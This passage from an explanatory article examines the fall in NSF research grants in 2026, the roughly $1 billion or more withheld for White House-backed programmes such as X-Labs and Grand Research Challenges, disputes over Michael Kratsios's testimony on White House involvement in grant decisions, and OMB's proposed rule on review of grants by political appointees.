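NSF spokesperson Michael England gave Physics Today other reasons. He said that the government shutdown in autumn 2025 had affected the timing of awards, and that NSF was focusing on longer and larger awards, which would "reduce administrative burden on researchers" (*The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, 2026). The six-week shutdown surely delayed NSF somewhat, but it doesn't explain why grants were still at least 38% below the FY2021–24 level in mid-September. A staff shortage is a more plausible cause of delay. The Hill reported that NSF had about 1,300 employees in February 2026, 35% fewer than a year earlier, and that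 its chief management officer called that "too low".

England's point about larger awards supports the first half of Whitesides's argument, that NSF was concentrating its money, but the posters alone do not. A 55% drop in grants and a 30% drop in money would seem to raise the money per grant by more than half, but some of that money went to paying off older grants. In physics, the number of awards fell by only about 13% while total funding fell further, so the average award apparently got smaller.

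### Did early-career scientists lose out?

Grant Witness's totals do not separate younger applicants from older ones, so Whitesides's claim needs other evidence, and there is some on both sides.

The graduate fellowships are the best evidence against him. NSF awarded a record 2,599 in 2026, after initially cutting the number to 1,000 the year before, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. Kratsios could have mentioned this, but the accounts of the exchange don't record that he did. The fellowships help students at the start of a PhD, but not new professors who need a first grant or the postdocs in their laboratories.

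Marcel Agüeros, the president of the American Astronomical Society, told Zhang that ordinary research grants mostly pay junior researchers. If he is right, fewer grants would hurt young scientists even when the grants go to senior ones. Lofgren cited AAU figures showing that major research universities accepted 15% fewer PhD applicants for autumn 2026 than the year before, and 13% fewer US applicants. Slow NSF grants are probably one reason, but universities also faced cuts at other agencies and had fewer foreign students, so it is hard to say how much of the drop NSF caused.

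AAU collected more specific accounts from its members. One university reported that it now waits an average of 395 days for an award on its successful proposals. At another, NSF told a researcher that it would fund two proposals in spring 2025, but the money never came. The researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member, and could no longer train the usual 10 to 12 undergraduates. AAU lobbies for research funding and had good reason to choose striking cases, but these effects are roughly what one would expect from a long delay at a small laboratory.

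New grants fell much more in some fields than in others. By August 19 the social science directorate had made 84 new grants, about 11% of its usual number, mostly in areas such as AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology, archaeology, political science, economics and geography had received none. In September, astronomy grants were down by half and materials research grants by more than 40%. Congress had instructed NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its FY2024 level. That limit applies to money rather than the number of grants, so the fall in grants does not by itself prove that NSF broke it.

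### The year-end count and the promised answer

NSF does not appear to have published a final count for FY2026. Quinn's figures come closest, with 6,200 grants and $6.3 billion as of September 17, down from 8,600 grants and $8.1 billion a year earlier. Citing contacts inside the agency, Grant Witness co-founder Scott Delaney told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making grants for the year.

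Nature had reached nearly the same number in August, about 6,100, by adding some 400 awards still waiting in NSF's grants office to the 5,684 already made. That is 46% below the FY2021–24 average. The 400 came from NSF's internal data, so this estimate is at least partly independent of Grant Witness. The final total is therefore probably between 6,000 and 6,500. The line Kratsios said he wanted to move did move after July, but it remained far from its earlier level.

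Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Physics Today that it would be unusual for NSF to carry its FY2026 research money into a second year, though the law allows it, because NSF has traditionally obligated such money in the first. A large leftover sum also carries a risk, since it can serve as a pretext for asking Congress to cancel the money, according to Good Science Project's *US science agencies have money; can they spend it?*

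There is no public sign that Kratsios sent Whitesides the answer he promised. In the August 6 letter, Whitesides and his co-signers complained about the slow grants but did not mention a reply. Kratsios may have answered privately after that.

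## Was National Science Foundation money being moved to White House projects?

Nature and the New York Times reported that NSF held back at least $1 billion from its research divisions in FY2026. Nature linked much of that money to Grand Research Challenges, an initiative led by Kratsios's office. There is no public evidence that any of the withheld money went to the Genesis Mission, although Genesis drew on other NSF funds.

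The dispute involved three programmes, which are easy to confuse because the White House supports all of them and each includes work on AI.

| Programme | What it is | Who runs it | Amount made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | AI, shared data and supercomputers for research | Began at DOE; OSTP coordinates more than 15 agencies | More than $5 billion in federal commitments |
| Grand Research Challenges | Competitions to reach research goals set in advance | NSF runs the competitions; OSTP reportedly leads the initiative | Two competitions of $33 million each |
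| X-Labs | Independent research teams outside the usual university grants | NSF | Up to $1.5 billion |

Genesis has its own "National Science and Technology Challenges", which the White House announced along with the $5 billion. These are separate from the similarly named Grand Research Challenges.

### Lofgren's question and Kratsios's answer

The August 6 letter from House Science Committee Democrats (2026) quotes Lofgren asking Kratsios where to find "the nearly $1 billion that we know is being clawed back from NSF Directorates" (the large divisions that award NSF's grants). She also asked about a $1.5 billion project that Nature had described as a "brainchild of the White House OSTP", and whether any of that morning's $5 billion pledge came from money Congress had appropriated to NSF.

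Kratsios responded to all of it by saying that he was not familiar with the details and that she should ask NSF. He then said the country should be more deliberate about pursuing "grand challenges". He pointed to the report he had released the night before and argued that only the government could gather the resources for such large projects, according to FedScoop. Lofgren replied that the committee did not disagree with some of those projects and mentioned its bipartisan support for quantum research and fusion, but she objected to what was happening to the rest of science.

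FedScoop wrote that Kratsios "denied the allegations", but the denial it quotes is about who picks NSF's proposals. He neither confirmed nor denied anything about the money in the exchanges that the letter reproduces.

It is also unclear which project Lofgren meant. The Democrats wrote in August that she had asked about Grand Research Challenges, but the $1.5 billion she mentioned is the size of X-Labs. If she meant X-Labs, Kratsios could at least have said what it was, since NSF had announced it publicly in May. If she meant Grand Research Challenges, she was asking about a programme that Nature described two days later.

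### The memo of June 18

Rumours that NSF was withholding $1 billion or more had circulated for months before the hearing. The first document to support them was an internal memo that the journal *Science* obtained in June. In it, the head of a unit within NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate told programme managers that their FY2026 budget was 30% below its FY2025 level of about $260 million (Mervis, 2026, *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*). The cut of about $78 million came with three and a half months of the fiscal year left, and would affect all the unit's core programmes as well as its centres and facilities.

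According to van Deelen (2026), a reporter for the earth-science magazine Eos, the unit's head also told staff to "pull back any award recommendations in the queue" and not to tell the affected scientists. An applicant whose proposal had already passed expert review could therefore lose the award without knowing it.

The cut was surprising because Congress had reduced NSF's overall budget by only 3%. It also affected more than one unit. Mervis found that NSF was trimming hundreds of basic research programmes by 20% to 30% or more, and van Deelen reported a $200 million cut in the biology directorate.

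Those percentages are higher than the average cut, since $1 billion is about 12% of the $8.1 billion that Congress had provided for NSF's eight research directorates. The figures are compatible if NSF spared some programmes and cut others more deeply.

Even a modest cut can take a lot of money away from new applicants. Suppose the programme our biologist applied to has $10 million for the year and owes $6 million on older grants, leaving $4 million for new applicants. If NSF cuts the programme's budget by 20%, the programme has $8 million but still owes $6 million. New applicants are left with $2 million, half of what they would have had.

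The memo also helps to explain why NSF was so slow to make new grants. "We just learned about our section budget for FY26," the unit's head wrote, five months after Congress had approved the money. Programme managers hesitate to recommend grants when they don't know how much they can spend. By June 15, NSF had made only an eighth as many new grants as in all of FY2025.

The memo is good evidence that at least one unit lost money even though Congress's budget gave little reason for the cut. It is much weaker evidence about where the money went, because none of the passages that Mervis and van Deelen quote mentions X-Labs, Grand Research Challenges or the White House. NSF declined to comment to Science.

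### Was the money for X-Labs?

Mervis's sources inside and outside NSF suspected that the agency's money was being moved to White House projects. A month before the memo, NSF had launched X-Labs, which offered perhaps half a dozen teams as much as $300 million each over six years. Each team would bring together researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs to work on a particular scientific or technological problem.

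People had reason to suspect this because NSF had not explained how it would pay for X-Labs. Van Deelen reports that the agency's FY2026 budget contained no money for the programme, yet NSF officials had expanded it and brought its launch forward. To start paying for X-Labs that year, NSF would have had to find the money elsewhere in its budget.

But X-Labs would not need $1 billion in one year. Its $1.5 billion comes to $250 million a year if spread evenly over six years. In September, NSF described the programme as an investment "over the next decade", which would make it about $150 million a year. NSF also planned to pay the teams as they reached agreed milestones. X-Labs could account for the whole $1 billion only if NSF set aside most of the programme's cost in advance.

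The timing doesn't fit very well either. On September 16, two weeks before the end of FY2026, NSF was still inviting proposals for X-Labs on AI for physical systems. It expected to open competitions on two more topics, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics", later in the year. NSF could hardly have made awards on any of these topics before October. It could have been saving FY2026 money for them, since it can use that money for two years, but this is only a suspicion.

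On August 17, NSF invited proposals for over $1.5 billion in foundational research through 12 new funding calls. This money is separate from the $1.5 billion for X-Labs. The calls support NSF's core research programmes, so they are closer to what the agency's critics wanted it to fund.

Julia Phillips, a former member of NSF's governing board, objected to both the cuts and X-Labs' applied focus. She told Mervis that NSF's mission is to support discovery, and that new technology also depends on discovery. NSF's acting head, Brian Stone, later wrote that universities "remain indispensable" but that some scientific goals need full-time teams and engineering capacity that call for a different kind of institution. Both could be right, and X-Labs might be a good idea even if NSF funded it badly.

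### Grand Research Challenges

Two days after the hearing, Nature reported a different destination for the money. Dan Garisto and Kaia Glickman wrote that, according to the Democrats' letter, $300 million was leaving NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate to fund an OSTP-led programme. That directorate contains the unit whose budget Science had seen. The $300 million and the $200 million from biology would together make up about half of the nearly $1 billion Lofgren had asked about, if the two reports measured the cuts in the same way.

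Lofgren and Whitesides responded with the letter dated August 6, which the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren made public on August 10 in *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (2026). They asked Kratsios to brief them by August 14 on what Grand Research Challenges was, how the administration was paying for it, and what part OSTP had played in NSF's internal processes.

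They also accused him of apparently misleading the committee. They called it "incomprehensible" that he had not known on July 22 about a programme that Nature described on July 24. They thought he had mocked them by saying "grand challenges" while dodging a question about a programme with almost the same name.

The second point is weak, because people in science policy use "grand challenges" for many ambitious goals, and Kratsios had published a long report about such goals the night before. The first is more persuasive, because the initiative reportedly belonged to his own office. He may not have known which NSF accounts the money came from, but it is hard to believe that he knew nothing about the initiative.

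The letter adds less evidence about the money than it seems to, because the Democrats relied on Nature's reporting for the $300 million. They said they also had "well corroborated sources", and they cited documents on file with the committee as evidence of OSTP's influence over NSF's decisions, but they did not publish the documents.

The fullest account came in late August, when Nature reported that NSF was holding back $1 billion of its budget. AIP's Zhang summarised the report as saying that the White House was withholding $1 billion for Grand Research Challenges. Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, gave a longer summary in *NSF Will Issue About 6,100 New Grants This Year* (2026). It says the money is in a central NSF account, outside the directorates' budgets, and that "much of" it, rather than all, is intended for Grand Research Challenges, which would focus on advanced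 materials and AI.

According to Granted, Neal Lane, who ran NSF from 1993 to 1998, said the agency had never before withheld so much of its budget in a single year.

A central account would explain how an NSF programme manager could truthfully tell an applicant that the reviewers loved a proposal but there was no money for it, even though the agency as a whole had plenty.

### What NSF and OSTP said

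NSF confirmed in September that Grand Research Challenges existed. Stone (2026) wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that the agency would announce a series of them "in the coming weeks and months". He presented them as "thesis-driven bets", alongside greater use of prizes and milestone payments. NSF would choose the objective and leave the method to the scientists. He discussed X-Labs separately, as a new kind of institution, which is a good reason to treat the two as different programmes.

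Stone said NSF's plans were consistent with Kratsios's report and with OSTP and OMB's FY2028 budget priorities. But he gave no budget or funding source in the passage on Grand Research Challenges.

The Democrats read more into Stone's statement than he wrote. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (2026), the House Science Committee Democrats said he had verified that NSF would move funding from programmes Congress had approved to "White House pet projects". Stone had confirmed that NSF was carrying out the White House's plans. It is reasonable to infer that new programmes would take money from existing ones when the budget isn't growing, but Stone did not write this in the passage announcing the challenges.

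Besides refusing to comment to Science in June, NSF declined to comment to Physics Today on the budget for mathematics and physical sciences, and to Zhang on the fall in awards. That doesn't prove the reports about its budget right, since agencies often refuse to discuss internal budgets. Still, if the directorates had received their full budgets, NSF could have shown this by publishing the figures.

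It is unclear whether OSTP gave the briefing that Lofgren and Whitesides had requested. Lofgren did not mention one in her September 11 statement, in which she complained that Stone and Kratsios were changing NSF "without congressional input or authorization".

### From $1 billion to $1.4 billion

On October 2, two days after the fiscal year ended, the New York Times reported that $1.4 billion had been withheld, about one-fifth of NSF's main research budget. The article described this as a way for the administration to work around Congress, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

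It isn't clear why this figure is $400 million higher than Nature's. NSF may have held back more money after August, or the Times may have counted money that Nature left out.

The Times's figure of $1.4 billion is believable, because it fits the spending data better than $1 billion does. By Mervis's account, Congress gave NSF about $220 million less for research in FY2026 than the year before. If NSF also withheld $1.4 billion, its spending should have fallen by about $1.6 billion. By Quinn's count, its spending was $1.8 billion behind the previous year's in mid-September, two weeks before the fiscal year ended. If NSF had withheld only $1 billion, about $600 million of that gap would need another explanation. This is a rough check, because the figures may not cover exactly the same accounts.

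Political Wire's headline says Trump is "diverting" the $1.4 billion, but the Times passage it quotes says NSF is "withholding" it. The difference matters because NSF can withhold money from its biologists without having spent it on anything else.

More of the plan became public on October 8, at a White House summit named after Kratsios's report. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026) presented programmes worth $6 billion in total, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026). This total is of little use in tracing NSF's missing money, because $2.4 billion of it consisted of computing credits and AI tools that 11 companies had promised to Genesis, including $1 billion from Nvidia. Another $1.8 billion was for a project to build AI models of cells, run by NIH, DOE and the research organisation Biohub, according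 to the University of Washington's summary of the announcements.

NSF's part was much smaller. It launched two Grand Research Challenge competitions of $33 million each, for a total of $66 million. That is less than 7% of the $1 billion that Nature had reported and less than 5% of the $1.4 billion that the Times had. NSF also announced an Office of Metascience, which will study the effectiveness of different ways to review and fund research.

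The competitions opened eight days into FY2027, so NSF could not have made awards from them in FY2026. That is what one would expect if NSF had been saving FY2026 money for a programme that wasn't ready. But the two competitions are far too small to use up that money. NSF may announce more challenges, since Stone promised a series. It could also put some of the money into X-Labs or return it to ordinary research, such as through the funding calls it opened in August.

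### Held up, clawed back or withheld?

Press accounts described the $1 billion differently. Scientific American wrote of nearly $1 billion in NSF grants "that have been held up". FedScoop reported that Lofgren asked about appropriated money the administration was taking from NSF for an OSTP-backed project.

According to the memo, NSF gave the unit a smaller budget, so the unit had to withdraw recommendations and could make fewer grants. That happens earlier in the process than "held-up grants" suggests, which is that NSF had chosen the projects and was slow to send the award letters. Nature counted about 400 grants like that in August, but at $500,000 each, the size of our biologist's grant, they would come to $200 million, a fifth of the total.

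Lofgren's description of money taken from the directorates is therefore closer to the document. Saying that NSF "withheld" the money would be slightly more accurate than "clawed back", which implies that the directorates had already received it. The unit in the memo had worked without a final budget until June, and then got less than it expected.

The money stayed in a central NSF account, and NSF is running the Grand Research Challenge competitions. The Democrats wrote that Kratsios was "absorbing" hundreds of millions of dollars from the agency, which could misleadingly suggest that OSTP took the money out of NSF. According to the reporting, control of the money moved from NSF's directorates to its leadership, which kept it for priorities that OSTP had reportedly set. The directorates could no longer spend it on proposals that scientists had sent them. This does not settle whether the law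 allows the change.

No public document appears to show who ordered the money withheld. Zhang, summarizing Nature, wrote that the White House was withholding it, while the Times reported that NSF was. These may be two descriptions of the same decision, since NSF had no confirmed director and Stone was openly following the White House's priorities.

### Did any of it go to Genesis?

According to the letter, Lofgren asked whether any of the $5 billion for Genesis came from money appropriated to NSF. The answer is almost certainly yes, because NSF had promised up to $583 million, and nearly all of that would ordinarily come from its appropriations. Scientific American reported that Kratsios told the committee Genesis would draw on NSF, and he could have repeated that without knowing the details of the agency's accounts.

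COSSA recorded the narrower question of whether the administration was diverting FY2026 appropriations to Genesis. That question is harder to answer and closer to what Lofgren seems to have been worried about.

The automated laboratories are the most plausible link. NSF had greatly expanded the programme without saying where the extra money came from, and it announced the awards a month after the memo. If NSF paid its full $380 million share upfront, as it did with most new grants in FY2026, the laboratories alone would have cost more than a third of $1 billion.

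But in late August, more than four weeks after NSF announced the laboratories, Nature still described the $1 billion as withheld. Money still in the central account could not already have paid for them. NSF may have taken money for the laboratories from other research, on top of the $1 billion. If NSF is instead paying for them year by year, it needs about $95 million annually, which it could have found without such deep cuts elsewhere.

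None of the withheld money is known to have gone to Genesis, but NSF has until September 2027 to use it and could put some into the Genesis dataset awards. It could also count a Grand Research Challenge on AI as a contribution to Genesis, in which case the same dollars would belong to both programmes.

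## Does the White House decide which grants are funded?

No public document shows White House officials picking which new proposals NSF funds, and Kratsios told the committee that they don't. But in May 2025 the White House sent a list of existing NSF grants to cancel, according to a message released in October 2026. Democrats say the message shows that he misled them. Whether it does depends on exactly what he denied.

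### What Kratsios denied

At the hearing, Lofgren displayed a chart of NSF's workflow for funding opportunities, which she said committee Democrats had received from a source at the agency the week before. One section was labelled "Coordination with DOGE and WH [the White House] take place outside of workflow". DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort, whose staff worked inside agencies. Lofgren said the chart seemed to confirm months of rumours that the White House was "directly interfering" with NSF. Kratsios answered that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding" at NSF, FedScoop reported.

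The chart is consistent with his answer, because NSF issues a funding opportunity before it has any proposals to choose from. The label suggests that NSF consulted the White House about which competitions to open or how to word them, but not that anyone there chose the winners. It also suggests that the agency's normal tracking system may have no record of the consultation.

Suzanne Bonamici and other Democrats also asked about reports that White House officials were taking part in NSF's review of proposals. Kratsios denied that the White House helped decide which proposals get funded, according to COSSA.

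George Whitesides said Democrats had been "directly informed" that OSTP officials were reviewing NSF grants, and asked whether Kratsios still maintained that nobody at OSTP played a role in approving them. Kratsios first answered only for himself: "I am not personally involved in any individual grant approvals." When Whitesides objected that this was a different answer, Kratsios said he wasn't aware of anyone at OSTP working on approvals and would never condone it. Whitesides then reminded him that lying to Congress is a felony. Kratsios said he knew that, and that "no one at OSTP is involved in individual grant-level decisions". The August letter from House Science Committee Democrats reproduces the exchange.

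Whitesides also asked whether OSTP was involved in "some kind of grouping of grant decisions". Kratsios said he didn't know what that meant and went back to individual grants, which Whitesides called "a little squishy". The question was vague, but it mattered because an official could block every grant on a topic, or every grant to a university, without looking at any proposals.

After the hearing, Whitesides told FedScoop that "a very reliable source" had said NSF sent grants to OSTP for approval at some point over the past year. He had mentioned this as a rumour on June 24, according to COSSA's *House Science Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Federal Research Funds*. AIP's *The Week of June 29, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF declined to comment on his June remarks. Whitesides was evidently more confident by July, but he has not identified the source or published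 anything that would let others check the claim.

In their August letter, the House Science Committee Democrats were more cautious than Lofgren had been at the hearing. They wrote that OSTP was "certainly" influencing NSF's funding notices and "potentially" influencing "at least a subset of grant decisions". The public evidence roughly supports this distinction between funding notices and grant decisions.

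### Where outsiders could step in

Suppose our biologist has sent NSF the $500,000 proposal. A programme officer, an NSF employee who knows the field, asks outside experts to review it and then recommends whether to fund it. The director of the relevant division generally makes the final decision. Both are career civil servants (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants*). The proposal then goes to the Office of Award Management, which checks the finances and issues the grant.

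The experts' reviews don't bind NSF. The agency says it has always treated them as advice, which it considers "in conjunction with agency-wide guidance" (NSF). The White House can influence which projects get funded by shaping that guidance, even if nobody there sees the biologist's proposal. Kratsios defended this kind of influence as part of OSTP's job.

NSF staff have alleged more direct interference. In July 2025, more than 100 of them signed a letter through their union, AFGE Local 3403, describing a "covert and ideologically driven secondary review process" run by "unqualified political appointees". Jesus Soriano, the union's president and an NSF programme officer, said staff had to screen proposals for words such as "woman", "Black" and "climate", and that some flagged proposals might never be reviewed.

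The appointees in the staff's complaint may have been DOGE staff, so the complaint is not necessarily about the White House. FedScoop's *How DOGE got into the National Science Foundation* reports that NSF listed three DOGE staff members as working in its director's office in 2025.

In April 2025, the NSF division that finalises grants began returning proposals that had already received final approval. New awards stopped completely on April 16, two days after DOGE staff came to the agency. Employees told reporters that NSF had essentially always funded proposals with final approval (Scientific American). The interference in 2025 therefore seems to have affected new grants as well as old ones, though this does not show that the White House chose which proposals to send back.

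In August 2025, Trump signed an executive order requiring political appointees, or people they designate, to approve new grants. In May 2026, OMB proposed a rule to carry out the order across the government, according to AIP's *The Week of June 1, 2026* (2026).

NSF had no political appointee to give the approval the order required. Its director would normally be one, but Stone, the acting head, had been the agency's chief of staff for nearly a decade. "Someone's making decisions," Whitesides told FedScoop. NSF could have complied with the order by sending grants to OSTP, which makes his source's account more plausible, but it could also have let Stone or another official review them.

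The order may also explain Lofgren's chart. It required appointees to review funding opportunities too, and NSF may have consulted the White House for that reason.

### The hold on Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale

The clearest sign that someone was overriding NSF's normal process for new grants came on April 9, 2026, more than three months before the hearing, when the Office of Award Management restricted new funding to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale. A note in an NSF database read "Future Awards to Organization on Hold". Nature obtained internal documents on the hold and published its report on May 27. Scientific American reprinted the report as *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*.

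The office had stalled 33 proposals from researchers at the four universities or their collaborators. All had passed expert review and received NSF's approval. They had waited an average of 91 days at a stage that normally took ten. Many had been stuck since before April 9, so the database note may have formalised an existing practice.

The four universities had received only 13 new grants so far that fiscal year, compared with 218 in 2024. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the hold, because NSF was slow to make awards everywhere and makes many of them in the summer. The waiting times are better evidence, because the office was processing other universities' grants at its usual speed.

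Political priorities don't explain the choice of proposals very well. About 85% were in mathematics, physical sciences and engineering, and several were in quantum information science, a field the administration says it wants to favour. The delays also affected at least one existing project, a Yale-led programme on predicting pandemics. It was still waiting for a payment of more than $2 million that a programme officer had approved on January 20. Many of its 40 members had left, and its leader expected to lay off the rest of the staff at Yale if the money didn't come.

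NSF declined to explain the hold. Staff told Nature that the agency uses such holds only in extreme cases, such as when a university closes or fails an audit. NSF could have had a compliance reason. In the same month, it suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not disclosed foreign funding. But NSF told Berkeley the allegation, while Princeton's dean for research said the agency had not informed the university of any blanket action.

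The White House denied that the administration was taking action against the four universities. The database note seems to contradict this, unless the White House meant that the hold was not a punishment or that NSF had acted on its own. Legal scholars told Nature that the new hold might violate a September 2025 ruling, in which a federal judge found the administration's earlier terminations of Harvard's grants illegal and permanently barred agencies from similar action against the university.

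NSF removed the note for Duke, Harvard and Yale on May 28, the day after Nature's report, and staff said it had released a few grants to Harvard and Duke. Princeton was not among the universities cleared that day. A week later, Democrats on the committee asked Stone why NSF had imposed the hold, why it had lifted it for three of the universities, and whether it had flagged any others since January 2025 (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, *Democratic Members Slam NSF for Covert Blacklisting of Universities*, 2026). They asked for an answer by June 9, but none appears to be public.

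The hold is more relevant to Kratsios's testimony than anything from 2025, because it stopped new awards only months before he spoke. It is also close to what Whitesides may have meant by a "grouping" of grant decisions. If a White House official ordered the hold, Kratsios's statement about the White House was at best badly misleading, but the reporting does not establish who ordered it.

### The records released in October

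In October 2026 the legal organisation Democracy Forward released NSF messages from April and May 2025, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Most were written by or about Zachary Terrell, one of the DOGE affiliates at NSF. According to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026), the messages suggest that Terrell recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress had required NSF to run. He also used a list of grants from the office of Florida's governor.

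In the message that bears on Kratsios's testimony, dated May 19, 2025, Terrell wrote, "WH just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated." He added that "we already did work on this" but said he thought NSF had not yet ended the grants on the new list.

The earlier work he mentioned was probably the April cancellations. NSF ended more than 400 grants worth around $328 million that month, and its director said it would stop supporting research meant to combat misinformation (Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025)). The White House seems to have been adding grants to cancel that the first round had missed.

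The message is good evidence that the White House was naming particular grants, because Terrell had no obvious reason to invent this in an internal message. But it's not clear who received the message or who at the White House had sent the list. The released copy doesn't show the list, so outsiders can't check whether NSF later canceled those grants.

Whitesides told FedScoop that the records showed Kratsios "tried to mislead Congress, if not outright lie to us". Democracy Forward said more mildly that they appeared to contradict his testimony. The group represents plaintiffs suing NSF over the cancelled grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*. That gives it a stake in the dispute, but the messages are the government's own.

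A White House spokesperson denied any contradiction, saying Kratsios was "speaking on behalf of OSTP, the agency he represents before Congress". The spokesperson also defended DOGE's work at NSF as guidance for carrying out Trump's order against diversity programmes, but that defence doesn't explain a list of misinformation grants. In the remarks FedScoop quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute that the White House had sent such a list.

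### Do the records contradict him?

Kratsios made several denials that differ in whom they cover and what they rule out.

| What Kratsios said | Whom it covers | What it rules out | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding" | The White House | Choosing among new proposals | A White House official approving or blocking a new award |
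| "no one at OSTP is involved in individual grant-level decisions" | OSTP | Decisions on single grants, arguably including cancellations | An OSTP official deciding the fate of one grant |
| He was "not aware of anyone at OSTP" working on grant approvals | OSTP, as far as he knew | Approving single grants | Proof that he knew of a case |

Terrell's message doesn't clearly contradict any of these statements. It shows the White House involved in cancelling grants, while Kratsios's statement about the White House concerned which proposals get funded. His statement about "grant-level decisions" could cover cancellations, but it was only about OSTP, and Terrell did not say which office had sent the list. Kratsios also spoke in the present tense, 14 months after the message. Whitesides therefore went too far when he told FedScoop that the records showed "exactly what Kratsios said was not happening".

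His complaint that Kratsios misled the committee is stronger. Democrats were asking whether the White House interfered with NSF's grants, and most listeners would have taken Kratsios's answer as a no. Cancelling a grant reverses an earlier decision to fund it, so the distinction may not mean much to a scientist who has lost one. If Kratsios knew about the list, he left out something the committee plainly wanted to know, but there is no public evidence that he knew.

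The White House's own defence is less convincing than the argument about dates and cancellations. Lofgren asked about the White House, and Kratsios said "the White House" in his reply. He was also testifying as Assistant to the President, a title printed above "The White House" on the cover of his written testimony (Kratsios). A witness may not know what every office in the White House is doing, but Kratsios could have limited his answer to OSTP, as he did when Whitesides questioned him.

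If "the White House" means only OSTP, his denial is also much weaker, because it would be true even if OMB or the president's other advisers were choosing NSF's grants. In that case, Lofgren never got an answer to her question.

That reading does not fully clear OSTP either. The Senate had confirmed Kratsios eight weeks before Terrell wrote his message, so if the list came from OSTP, Kratsios was already running the office.

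### What would settle it

A single email in which an OSTP official approved or rejected a specific proposal would disprove Kratsios's firmest denial. Investigators would also need evidence of what he knew on July 22 to show that he lied and was not simply mistaken. Terrell's full message would help less because it is about cancellations in 2025, but it could show whether the list came from OSTP.

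Proving him right would be harder. NSF could publish the approval history of its FY2026 awards, including those of the 33 stalled proposals. If only NSF staff appeared in those records, that would support him, but it might not be enough because, according to the chart's label, coordination with the White House happened outside the workflow. Investigators would also have to examine emails and messages, and question the people involved under oath. Stone would be an obvious witness, though by October he was leaving NSF, according to FedScoop.

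In May 2026, Democratic senators asked for communications between the White House and NSF's leadership (Harvey, *Dem lawmakers question Trump firing of science advisers*, 2026). After the midterms, Lofgren listed political appointees' role in grant awards among the subjects she planned to investigate (FedScoop). On November 12, she told more than 30 agencies, companies and individuals to preserve their records. Her letters to agency heads said this included government communications on personal devices and in encrypted messaging apps (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026).

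## Should scientists or officials choose what research to fund?

Kratsios told the committee that the White House does not pick NSF's grants, but he defended a proposed rule that would let political appointees veto them. OMB published the proposed rule on May 29, 2026, and Congress has barred it from finalizing the rule before December 11. In his July report, Kratsios makes a reasonable case that agencies should experiment with how they award grants. His evidence gives much less support to letting appointees overrule grant reviewers.

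### What the rule would let appointees do

The proposed rule would revise the Uniform Guidance, the common rulebook for federal grants. OMB issued the proposal with 41 other agencies and departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

Suppose that outside experts like our biologist's $500,000 proposal and NSF staff select it for funding. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), the proposal would also have to pass a "pre-issuance review" by a senior appointee, or by someone the appointee designates. This would apply to every discretionary award, meaning every grant for which the agency chooses the recipient. The appointee would have to apply a list of principles, including these:

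- Where applicable, an award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".
- It must not support racial preferences, illegal immigration, the denial that sex is binary, or anything that would "promote anti-American values".
- All else being equal, institutions with lower overhead rates should get preference.
- Research grants should go to a mix of recipients, some likely to produce quick results and others with a chance of a long-term breakthrough.
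- Rigorous, reproducible work should count for more than an institution's prestige.

Few scientists would object to valuing rigour over prestige, but two appointees could interpret "anti-American values" very differently, and the biologist could lose the grant under either interpretation.

Agencies could still use peer review, but only as advice, as NSF already does. The larger change is that appointees "must not ministerially ratify or routinely defer to the recommendations of others" and must use their own judgment. An NSF official who knows little about lithium chemistry can now sensibly defer to reviewers who do, but an appointee who did so routinely would break the rule.

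The review is mainly a veto, because it applies to proposals that an agency has already selected. Kratsios told the committee that the rule was necessary because of a "real decline" in grants aimed at groundbreaking or "out-of-the-box" ideas, Scientific American reported. But while an appointee could stop the biologist's grant, the provision doesn't set out a way to rescue a bold proposal that the reviewers turned down.

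The rule would also make it easier to end a grant early. Agencies can already terminate an award that no longer serves their priorities. The Congressional Research Service explains that the new wording would let them terminate one whenever they found that doing so was in their interest. They could also suspend grants on similar grounds.

Other parts of the rule would help applicants. OMB encourages agencies to ask for a few-page statement of interest before inviting a full proposal, which could save scientists months of wasted work. It also encourages awards with budget periods longer than a year.

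### How the rule builds on the August 2025 order

Appointee review comes from Executive Order 14332, which Trump signed on August 7, 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as the most notable of several that the rule would write into regulation. The order is already administration policy, whether or not OMB finishes the rule.

A regulation would last longer than an executive order. A new president can revoke an order with a signature, but generally has to propose a new rule and take public comments to undo a regulation. Each agency now adopts OMB's rulebook in its own regulations, but OMB also wants its future changes to apply automatically to all the agencies that joined the proposal.

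### Where the rule stands

OMB had hoped to finish by October 1. Counts of the public comments differ widely. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) put the total at almost half a million a week after the comment period closed, while *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) gives at least 164,000. *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change* (Kovac, 2026) is probably right in its headline that most scientists oppose the change, but people who comment on a rule are not a representative sample of scientists or the public.

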